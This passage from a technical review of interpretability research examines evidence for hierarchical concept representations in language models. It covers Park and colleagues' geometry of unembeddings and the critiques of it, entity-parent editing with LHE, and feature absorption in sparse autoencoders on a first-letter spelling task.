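### What adding "animal" may change

Each concept has a list of tokens that belong to it, and one concept is a child of another if its list lies inside the other's. A vector $\mathbf{v}$ represents a parent $W$ if, for every context and every $\alpha > 0$,

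$$P(W \mid \mathbf{c}+\alpha\mathbf{v}) > P(W \mid \mathbf{c}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Z \mid \mathbf{c}+\alpha\mathbf{v}) = P(Z \mid \mathbf{c}).$$

The equality must hold for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$ and for every contrast among $W$'s children. For example, adding the "animal" vector should make both "mammal" and "bird" more likely without changing their relative probability. If it favoured mammals over birds, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The definition therefore includes the second claim in the previous section's table, that changing a parent does not change the contrasts among its children.

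The softmax then forces every animal word to have the same dot product with the animal vector. "Dog" against "cat" is a contrast within "animal", so their ratio must stay fixed, which requires $\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{g}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{g}_{\text{cat}}) = 0$. The same holds for any two animal words, and also for any two non-animal words. With a suitable origin and $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1,

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g}_y = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad b>0 .$$

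Park and colleagues then rescale $\mathbf{v}$ to length $b$. This gives each concept a vector with a definite length, so subtracting one concept's vector from another's makes sense.

Suppose four words have three-dimensional unembeddings. The vectors that meet the conditions are $\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}} = (1,1,0)$, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}} = (2,0,0)$ and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{bird}} = (0,2,0)$. The last column of the table uses a skewed "animal" vector for comparison.

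| Word | $\mathbf{g}_y$ | Logit change from $(1,1,0)$ | Logit change from $(1.5,0.5,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | $(2,0,1)$ | 2 | 3 |
| cat | $(2,0,-1)$ | 2 | 3 |
| eagle | $(0,2,0)$ | 2 | 1 |
| car | $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |

The correct vector multiplies each animal's probability relative to "car" by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and leaves the ratios among the animals unchanged. The skewed vector also raises every animal's probability relative to "car", but it multiplies the probability of "dog" relative to "eagle" by 7.4.

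The difference between the two children, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{bird}} = (2,-2,0)$, has a dot product of 0 with the correct animal vector and 2 with the skewed one. The correct animal vector is also perpendicular to what "mammal" adds to it, since $(1,1,0)\cdot(1,-1,0) = 0$. Park and colleagues prove both perpendicularity relations in general, and a similar one for chains such as organism, animal, mammal.

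The proof needs the causal inner product as well as the equal dot products. If mammals were at $(2,1)$, birds at $(2,-1)$ and all other words at $(0,0)$, then $\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}} = (2,0)$ and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}} = (0.8,1.6)$ would have the required dot products with every word, but $\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}})$ would be $-2.4$ rather than $0$. Whether a parent is perpendicular to its children's refinements therefore depends partly on the coordinates.

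The definition also specifies how a parent vector must affect the children, but doesn't require that changing the child leave the parent unchanged. In the four-word example, let all the logits start at 0, so that the probability of an animal is 0.75. Adding $\mathbf{v}_{\text{bird}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{mammal}}$ lowers "dog" and "cat" by 4 and raises "eagle" by 4, which brings the probability of an animal to 0.98, even though the added vector is perpendicular to "animal". So perpendicular vectors don't guarantee the fourth claim in the table when the output is a probability. Park, Nief and colleagues later developed a steering method for this layer in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), and proved that it changes a target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible.

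### The measurements on Gemma and LLaMA-3

The experiments use LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. For each concept in WordNet, Park and colleagues collected the words below it in the hierarchy, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector by finding a direction along which the projections of its words have a high average and low variance.

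Only one experiment is called an intervention. It scales a parent-level contrast, such as animal minus plant, to length 1 and adds it to Gemma's context vector. The results are the mean and standard deviation of the change in logit difference over all pairs of words.

| Added contrast | Change in that contrast | Contrast between children | Change in the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
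| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the parent contrasts move a great deal and the child contrasts hardly at all, as the definition requires. But the standard deviation is 1.22, so the ratio between an individual mammal word and an individual reptile word often changes by a factor of three. In a real context, where a few words have most of the probability, the balance between mammals and reptiles could shift by that much.

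The small averages for the child contrasts are also weak evidence for a hierarchy. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 along every direction, so adding any vector of length 1 changes the logit difference between two randomly chosen words by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The changes in the table's child contrasts have about this mean and spread. A random vector would probably have changed the mammal–reptile contrast just as little, though it wouldn't have changed the plant–animal contrast by 5.

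The size of the parent effects needs a correction too, because the experiment fitted the vectors to the same words it tested them on. If the "parent contrast" were the difference between the averages of two groups of 50 random whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions, its expected effect on those same vectors would be about $\sqrt{2048\,(1/50+1/50)} \approx 9$. The real concepts may have many more words, which would make this artefact smaller, but an effect of 5 or 14 on the fitted words does not by itself show that the words have anything in common.

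Park and colleagues calculated this table from the unembedding matrix alone, without running any text through the model, because the change in a logit difference doesn't depend on the context. Replacing all of Gemma's transformer layers with untrained ones would not change any of the numbers.

Park and colleagues ran a better test of the parent vectors, which they present as geometry. For each concept, they fitted the vector on 70% of that concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most concepts, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the average for held-out members also dropped to about 0.

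At this layer, a concept's projection onto the parent vector equals, up to a constant, the change in its logit when the vector is added. The held-out test therefore amounts to an intervention on hundreds of concepts. Adding a vector estimated from some animals raises the logits of other animals by a similar amount, which meets the previous section's requirement for a shared parent direction. Results were similar for the verbs in Gemma and the nouns in LLaMA-3.

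The remaining measurements compare concept vectors with one another. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, and similarity falls with distance in WordNet. Park and colleagues expected this because siblings share their parent's component, but in the four-word example the sibling vectors are perpendicular even though both contain the animal vector. The similarity also fits poorly with the equal-dot-product result, under which the mammal vector should have a dot product of 0 with every bird word. If the estimated bird vector is close to the average of the bird words, a positive similarity means that adding the mammal vector also makes bird words more likely. The held-out test would not detect this because it compares members with random words, not siblings.

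### Random word lists

The most prominent result is that parent vectors are nearly perpendicular to the differences between child and parent. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in concepts without any hierarchy. Categories they made up from unrelated words showed it, as did categories in a random, untrained unembedding matrix. "Joy" and "sadness" also came out perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

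They explain this by the number of dimensions and the whitening. Two random vectors of length 1 in $n$ dimensions have an average dot product of 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.022 for Gemma. Whitening then pushes the unembeddings further apart. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all of them exactly perpendicular, and the theorems would hold for any invented hierarchy. This is because the arithmetic in the four-word example doesn't depend on what the words mean, so "toaster", "penguin", "cactus" and "car" would work equally well.

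Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, but whitening can still have a large effect on small groups. Suppose that before whitening, mammals are at $(2,1)$ and birds at $(2,-1)$, each group makes up 1% of the vocabulary, and all other words are at the origin. The cosine between mammals and birds is 0.6. Over the whole vocabulary, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.28 and the second of 0.14. Subtracting the mean and dividing by these standard deviations moves mammals to about $(7.0, 7.1)$ and birds to $(7.0, -7.1)$, for a cosine of $-0.01$. In a real model, other words also vary along these directions, so the effect is weaker. Park and colleagues found that the parent-child pattern disappears in Gemma without whitening. They take this to support the causal inner product, but the critics' explanation also predicts it.

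The critique also covers the polytopes that Park and colleagues use to represent sets of siblings. Each polytope has one corner per child, so mammal, bird and fish form a triangle. Golechha and colleagues got the same shapes from random categories. This is unsurprising because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in 2,048 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

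### The added baselines

Park and colleagues accepted that the first version of their paper had too few baselines and added two. One replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between this random parent and the child-minus-parent difference is far from 0, and they conclude that high dimensionality alone can't explain why the cosine is near 0 for true parents.

This baseline doesn't support that conclusion, because subtracting an unrelated vector is enough to make the cosine negative. If a child $\mathbf{a}$ and a random parent $\mathbf{b}$ are perpendicular and equally long, then $(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{b} = -\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$, and the cosine between $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is $-0.71$. The baseline would therefore be far from 0 even if every concept vector were random.

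The second baseline shuffles the unembeddings among the words, so that each concept keeps the size and nesting of its word list but loses its meaning. With the full lists, the shuffled concepts were as perpendicular as the real ones. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix, using averages of random vectors. If a parent's vector $\mathbf{v}_w$ averages $N$ random whitened vectors in $d$ dimensions, and its child's vector $\mathbf{v}_z$ averages some of the same ones, then with high probability

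$$\mathbf{v}_z\cdot\mathbf{v}_w \approx \frac{d}{N} \approx \lVert\mathbf{v}_w\rVert^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (\mathbf{v}_z-\mathbf{v}_w)\cdot\mathbf{v}_w \approx 0 .$$

Nested word lists are enough to produce the pattern, which supports the critics.

To remove the nesting, Park and colleagues estimated every vector from its own random 70% of the words. The real concepts stayed close to 0, but the shuffled ones moved to about $-0.2$. They conclude that the pattern reflects meaning.

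The same averages explain the $-0.2$. Only 70% of the words used for the child are now also in the parent's sample, so $\mathbf{v}_z\cdot\mathbf{v}_w$ falls to $0.7\lVert\mathbf{v}_w\rVert^2$. If the parent has $r$ times as many words as the child, the cosine becomes $-0.3/\sqrt{r-0.4}$, which is $-0.24$ for $r=2$ and $-0.19$ for $r=3$. Shuffled concepts fail because their words have nothing in common beyond the overlap between the samples, while real concepts pass because a different sample of animal words gives nearly the same vector. The split baseline thus shows that a random list of words would not pass, but it detects the common component already visible in the held-out test and doesn't show that a network has a special arrangement for parents and children.

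Nava and Wyart also reproduced the pattern without a network, which shows that word statistics can explain the geometry. They built vectors from a formula in which the co-occurrence of two words depends only on their distance in WordNet, then estimated concept vectors with Park and colleagues' method and the same 70% samples. Parent vectors were nearly perpendicular to the differences between child and parent vectors, in both the artificial data and Gemma's unembeddings. The match was approximate even without noise, and the artificial vectors varied more than Gemma's.

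That explanation concerns where the parent direction comes from and doesn't change its effect. The unembedding matrix converts this layer directly into logits, so adding the direction still raises the logits of animal words even if training learned it from co-occurrence. For most of the WordNet concepts, one direction raises the logits of held-out members by similar amounts, and shuffled concepts have no such direction. This finding holds despite the critique and supports the first claim in the previous section's table, with the final logits as the output. The evidence that child contrasts stay unchanged is much weaker, because it consists of three averages that a random vector could probably match.

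The third claim, that later child features depend on the parent, can't be tested at the output layer because the logits are linear in the context vector, so no parent component can gate a child's logit. The experiments also don't involve running the model on text, so they don't show whether Gemma itself moves the context vector along the animal direction when it processes text about animals.

Park and colleagues state that they do not address the internal layers, and that estimating the causal inner product by whitening works only for the final layer. The output-layer geometry may not hold in the internal layers. When Nava and Wyart compared the middle layers of Gemma and Llama with their co-occurrence model, the match was above chance but much weaker than for the unembeddings. Muchane and colleagues nevertheless used this geometry to design dictionaries for internal activations.

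## Changing an entity's parent category in the intermediate layers

A vector added in the intermediate layers passes through later attention and MLP layers, so its effect also depends on how those layers process it, unlike that of a vector added at the output layer. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested this kind of intervention on named entities. For example, they replaced the vector for a city's country with the vector for another country and measured which country the model's output then favored. They call the method Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE).

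The data consist of five hierarchies: locations (e.g. from Osaka up to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia), persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. Every entity has exactly one parent. Sakata and colleagues kept only the child-parent pairs that the model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 places but only 202 persons at the lowest level. They then split each hierarchy by its main branches. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

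### Mapping a child to its parent and back

Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the child's activation at the last token of its name, and $\mathbf{o}$ the parent's activation at a later layer, averaged over the tokens of its name. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, $\mathbf{s}$ comes from layer 12 and $\mathbf{o}$ from layer 21. The model computes $\mathbf{o}$ from $\mathbf{s}$ by a complicated function $F$, which LHE approximates by $W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$.

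The matrix $W$ comes from the model's own slopes. The Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$ at a child $\mathbf{s}_i$ lists how much each number in the parent's activation would change per small change in each number of the child's. LHE averages over eight examples:

$$W = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[F(\mathbf{s}_i) - J_i\mathbf{s}_i].$$

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced this estimate for relations such as "plays the instrument". Sakata and colleagues estimate a separate map for each depth of each hierarchy, so one map goes from city to country, another from country to region and a third from region to continent.

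An edit requires the reverse step, from a parent to the child activation that would produce it. Inverting all of $W$ works badly because it amplifies directions that barely affect the parent. If $W$ doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.01, the inverse maps $\mathbf{o}-\mathbf{b} = (2, 0.1)$ to $(1, 10)$, which lies mostly along the second coordinate. A low-rank pseudo-inverse $W^\dagger$ inverts only the $k$ strongest directions and ignores the others, so with $k=1$ it gives $(1, 0)$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $k$ is 160 out of 4,096.

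The vector for parent $c$ is the average of $W^\dagger(\mathbf{o}_n-\mathbf{b})$ over the examples $n$ with that parent, scaled to length 1. Because this calculation starts from the parent's activation, a map estimated on European cities can also provide a vector for Japan.

### The edit and the success rule

To move a child from parent $c$ to parent $c'$, Sakata and colleagues change the activation at the last token of the child's name:

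$$\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} + \beta\,\lVert\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\rVert\,(\mathbf{v}_{c'}-\mathbf{v}_c) \quad\text{at every layer } \ell.$$

The procedure comes from *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023), which edits every layer because attention at earlier layers would otherwise read the unedited child. The total edit is therefore large, since the residual stream carries each addition forward. Chanin and colleagues used $\beta = 0.075$ for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. If the activation's length stayed constant, the additions along each vector would sum to 2.4 times that length. Sakata and colleagues give no value for $\beta$.

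An edit succeeds if the new parent ends up more probable than the old one. A name with several tokens is scored by its least probable token. This rule is lenient because an edit that lowers "India" from 0.9 to 0.01 and raises "Japan" to 0.02 counts as a success, even though the model would probably answer something else. Hernandez and colleagues instead required the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

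Before the edit, Llama 3.1 8B answers "India" for Silvassa, a city in India. Subtracting the "part of India" vector and adding the "part of Japan" vector at the last token of "Silvassa" changes the answer to "Japan". The same kind of edit makes the model classify Hank Aaron, a baseball player, as a soccer player.

The edit fails for LeBron James, who remains a basketball player when the target is "tennis player". Sakata and colleagues don't explain why. Later tokens can still attend to the unedited "LeBron", but they can also attend to the unedited "Hank". The success rule also doesn't distinguish a near miss from no effect.

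### Decoding scores and editing scores

Sakata and colleagues report two scores. Accuracy is how often the predicted parent is correct, where the predicted parent is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation. Causality is the share of edits that succeed. They compare LHE with two other ways of finding parent vectors. Input averaging takes the mean activation of a parent's children, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) learns directions that separate the children of different parents. The table gives accuracy first and causality second, for Llama 3.1 8B.

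| Method | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input averaging | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| SVM | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| LHE | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

LHE scores highest throughout, even though the SVM was trained on some of the test data. LHE's edits also work on branches that were not used to estimate the maps, which supports the claim that later layers use a parent direction shared by many children.

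But the comparison may be unfair to input averaging, because the average activations of two groups usually share a large component, which cancels in the edit. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.95, their difference has length 0.32, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. At the same $\beta$, the averaging edit would then be less than a quarter as large. A random vector of matched size would also have been a useful baseline.

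The next table compares four models on the examples that all of them answered correctly, again with accuracy first.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
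| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, LHE decodes an organism's parent correctly 80% of the time but changes it only 12% of the time. For research topics, all four models have an accuracy above 0.5 and a causality below 0.2. Llama 3.1 8B's causality on research topics fell from 0.35 to 0.12 after the restriction to shared examples, so the result depends a good deal on which examples are used.

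Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations Qwen3 14B uses for word prediction may not be linear, but their results with a different prompt make this less convincing. The main experiments use a multiple-choice prompt that tells the model to output one of the listed options exactly as written. In an appendix, they instead use plain sentences such as "panther is a", preceded by five completed examples. Edits succeed much more often with this prompt, as these causality scores show.

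| Model | Organisms, multiple choice | Organisms, plain | Research topics, multiple choice | Research topics, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Qwen3 14B's accuracy on organisms is 0.80 with either prompt, but changing the prompt raises its causality from 0.12 to 0.47, so a linear edit can change many of its answers. Input averaging reaches slightly higher causality, 0.54, on the plain prompt, so LHE doesn't find the most effective vectors for this model.

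### Possible reasons for the gap

A model may use the parent category even when the parent is easier to decode than to edit, because the direction that best detects a property may not be the one that best changes it. For example, a detector can subtract a coordinate to cancel noise, and adding that coordinate back doesn't change the property. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding side effects on unrelated text constant. The best direction for detection differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. LHE uses the same vector for detection and steering.

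The prompt can also limit an edit. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small edit $\mathbf{v}$ on a concept's probability into three factors:

$$\Delta p \approx \sigma(J\mathbf{v})\;\sigma(\mathbf{r})\;\mathrm{Corr}(\mathbf{r}, J\mathbf{v}).$$

$J\mathbf{v}$ is the change in the logits, $\mathbf{r}$ is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, and the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures whether the edit affects the output, the second whether the prompt leaves the concept's total probability far enough from 0 and 1 for an edit to change it, and the third whether the edit favors the concept's tokens.

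If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $q$, the second factor is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.03 when $q$ is 0.001. So if a multiple-choice prompt makes the model nearly certain of the old parent, any new parent would be hard to promote, no matter which vector is used. In experiments on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, a low second factor reduced the effect by 95%. Shafran and Geva also found that the directions that strongly influence the output change with the context. LHE, however, uses one average vector for all contexts.

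The choice of layer probably also contributes. In Llama-2-7B, Chanin and colleagues found that vectors from earlier layers were better for editing, while vectors from later layers were better for decoding. Sakata and colleagues chose the layers with the best average of the two scores. The child's layer was therefore 12 of 28 and 12 of 32 in the Llama models, but 20 of 36 and 25 of 40 in the Qwen models, which have lower causality on most domains. With two models from each family, we can't tell whether the layer or the family is responsible.

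The answer also might not come from the edited token. Chanin and colleagues note that attention sometimes supplies a fact directly to the position where the model answers. The child's activation could then contain a decodable copy of the parent that the answer doesn't depend on, like the unit with zero output weight in Geiger and colleagues' example.

Research topics also have the lowest accuracy, so the map may be poor there. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that such maps work best when the model associates the answer with the entity anyway. They scored this association with the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and the score had a correlation of 0.74 with the map's performance across 28 relations. The model may associate a topic called "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior" with search engines rather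 than with its official parent, "Information Systems".

The Jacobian estimate can also miss linear relations. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found relations it had missed by training linear maps directly on the model's answers.

Sakata and colleagues' clearest evidence that decoding and editing rely on different features comes from transfer between domains. When they applied a map estimated on one domain to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. The vectors that change a city's country are of little use for changing an athlete's sport, so the edits provide no evidence of a general mechanism for moving an entity to another parent.

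### Does the edit carry up the tree?

These edits don't require the categories to be nested. Hernandez and colleagues used the same method to change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, which involves no hierarchy. A hierarchy also requires the levels to agree, so an edit that moves Cairo from Egypt to Japan should also move it from Africa to Asia.

Sakata and colleagues did not ask the edited model about the entity's higher ancestors or other facts about it. Their success rule compares only the old and new immediate parents. Cairo appears in their paper only as a decoding example, in which the maps correctly give Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa. Their editing examples would not reveal an inconsistency at the top level either, because India and Japan are both in Asia and all the sports players are athletes.

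Each level of the hierarchy has its own decoding map, so the decoded categories can be inconsistent across levels. For Leping, a city in China, the decoded country is India but the decoded region is Eastern Asia.

If the model works out the continent from the country, an edit from Egypt to Japan should change the answer to Asia. If later layers instead use separate information about the continent from the "Cairo" token, the answer should remain Africa. The edit might also change the continent directly. If a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement, then $\mathbf{v}_{\text{Japan}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{Egypt}}$ includes $\mathbf{v}_{\text{Asia}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{Africa}}$.

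Some benchmarks count it as an error if editing a city's country also changes its continent. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity while leaving others alone. *MIB* (2025) uses *RAVEL* with a causal model in which a city's country, continent and language are separate variables, so an edit to the country should not affect the answer about the continent. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains a subspace to change a city's language without changing its country or continent. If similar training could change the country alone, it would show that the model can place Cairo in both Japan and Africa. But it wouldn't show whether an ordinary country edit also changes the continent, because the training rewards leaving the continent unchanged.

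Experiments that edit a model's weights suggest that changing one fact often fails to change the facts that follow from it. The RippleEdits benchmark tests the consequences of changing a fact. One of its tests, described in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), changes who Prince's sibling is and then asks for the sibling's profession. This has the same form as changing Cairo's country and asking for the country's continent. In 100 edits reported in *SUIT* (2025), the best method got such combined facts right 50% of the time.

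In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) ran a closer equivalent. They assigned subjects to new categories in Llama-2 7B and tested the model on the subjects' properties. If a cobra is reassigned as a dog, for example, the correct answer is that it barks. When they used ROME, a method that edits weights, the model gave the new category in 78% of cases. It answered correctly for 43% of the properties that should have changed and 76% of those that should have stayed the same. People asked to imagine the same changes were correct for 86% and 91%, respectively.

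A similar test of LHE would keep the edit in place while the model answers further questions about the same entity. The edits would need to include moves within a continent as well as between continents, to check that the model's answer about the continent changes only when the entity moves to a different one.

| Question about the edited Cairo | Egypt → Japan | Egypt → Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | Japan | Morocco |
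| Which continent is it in? | Asia | Africa |
| When was it founded? | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Replacing Cairo's whole activation with Osaka's would be a useful comparison. The model should then give Osaka's country and continent but lose the facts about Cairo. A good edit should come close to this replacement on country and continent, and to the unedited model on facts about Cairo.

The test should also vary how closely the entity resembles the members of its new category. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied how models decide whether a robin has a property just ascribed to birds. The subspaces that controlled the answers reflected both category membership and similarity. If an edit changes Cairo's country to Japan, the model might therefore attribute Japanese properties to Cairo because its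 activation has become more like that of a Japanese city, without inferring those properties from the new country.

If the continent did change, an experimenter could help explain why by estimating the direction that distinguishes Asian from African cities, removing that component from $\mathbf{v}_{\text{Japan}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{Egypt}}$ and repeating the test. If the model still answered Asia, that would suggest that later layers derive the continent from the country. If it answered Africa but still gave Japan as the country, the original edit had probably changed the continent directly.

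## Ablating parent and child latents in a spelling task

Sakata and colleagues edited directions they had estimated from labelled parents. When an experimenter ablates a sparse dictionary's latents instead, the result also depends on how the dictionary divides a parent and its children among them. Chanin and colleagues ran the first causal test in which this division mattered. In their spelling task, a latent for "starts with S" did not fire on some words that start with S, and narrower latents supplied the first-letter information instead.

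### The task and the main latent

In this hierarchy, the parent features are first letters and the child features are the words that start with them, so "starts with S" is the parent of "short". A language model receives each token as one vector, without its letters, so it has to learn spelling during training. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B with solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded and edited the residual stream at the word in the unsolved example, a few tokens before the model answers.

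The dictionaries came mostly from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, in widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of them and trained their own for the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. Each probe learns one direction. The probe for S, for example, predicts "starts with S" when the activation's projection onto that direction exceeds a threshold. The letter's main latent is the one whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Choosing the latent that best predicts the letter on its own instead gave nearly identical results.

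A letter can also have several main latents. In one dictionary, one latent fires on words with a lowercase "l" and another on words with an uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues count this as ordinary feature splitting. They add a latent to the main set if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, where F1 combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the letter's words on which the latents fire).

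No dictionary's main latents matched the probes. The errors depended on L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. The main latents had high precision but low recall at low L0, where they missed many of the letter's words, and high recall but low precision at high L0.

To measure a latent's effect on spelling, Chanin and colleagues set it to zero and recorded the change in

$$m = z_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y} z_l ,$$

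where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong ones. An edit that raises all 26 logits equally leaves $m$ unchanged.

### The word "short"

The worked example comes from a dictionary for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its main S latent, number 6510, has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt it fired on every S-word except "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired on that word instead.

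The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other S-words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 changed $m$ by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

This result could mean that the model uses the S direction that latent 1085 supplies, or that it derives the letter from the word's identity, "short". To test which, Chanin and colleagues projected the probe direction out of the latent's contribution and ablated only the remainder. The effect disappeared. The contribution's cosine with the probe direction is 0.12, so the remainder is still 99% as long as the whole contribution ($\sqrt{1-0.12^2} \approx 0.993$), and the size of the edit can't explain the difference.

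They also tried to change the letter by setting the true letter's main latent to zero and raising a random new letter's main latent to its usual value. This worked best in layers 7 to 9 and with the narrower dictionaries. Results varied by token, and some switched completely while others did not respond at all. Absorption is one possible reason for the failures, because the old letter's direction stays in the activation if another latent supplied it.

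### Why sparsity produces absorption

Chanin and colleagues' proof uses a parent direction $\mathbf{p}$ and a child direction $\mathbf{r}$, perpendicular and of length 1. The input is $\mathbf{p}$ for a parent without this child and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}$ with it. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption in two latents:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $\mathbf{p}-\delta\mathbf{r}$ | $\mathbf{p}$ |
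| Child | $\mathbf{r}$ | $\mathbf{r}+\delta\mathbf{p}$ |

On the input $\mathbf{p}$, the parent latent has an activation of 1 and the child latent 0. On $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}$, the parent latent has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the child latent 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{r}+\delta\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but total activity on a child input is $2-\delta$. Suppose the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. The average activity, which the loss penalises, is then $0.20 + 0.05\,(2-\delta)$. This average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

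Many dictionaries fix the length of decoder directions at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the decoders and shrinking the activations. The child latent's activation must then be $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1. The average still falls, but only to about 0.27.

Dictionaries that keep the $k$ largest latents have no activity penalty, but full absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a toy dictionary of this type too. (For absorption in the sense used in *HiPACE*, Zhang derives a threshold for the sparsity penalty.)

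In a toy experiment with these frequencies and features of fixed strength, the trained dictionary showed full absorption. When the two features fired independently, it recovered both. When the parent feature's strength varied, absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child latent supplied the other 0.78 of the parent direction. When the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent stopped firing. Activation coverage ignores how strongly a latent fires, so it would count the case where the parent latent fired at 0.22 as a normal parent-child pair.

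The loss depends only on the activations, so a dictionary would show the same absorption whether or not the network uses $\mathbf{p}$. Absorption is therefore evidence that the features occur together in a hierarchy, but not that later layers use that hierarchy.

### What latent ablation can distinguish

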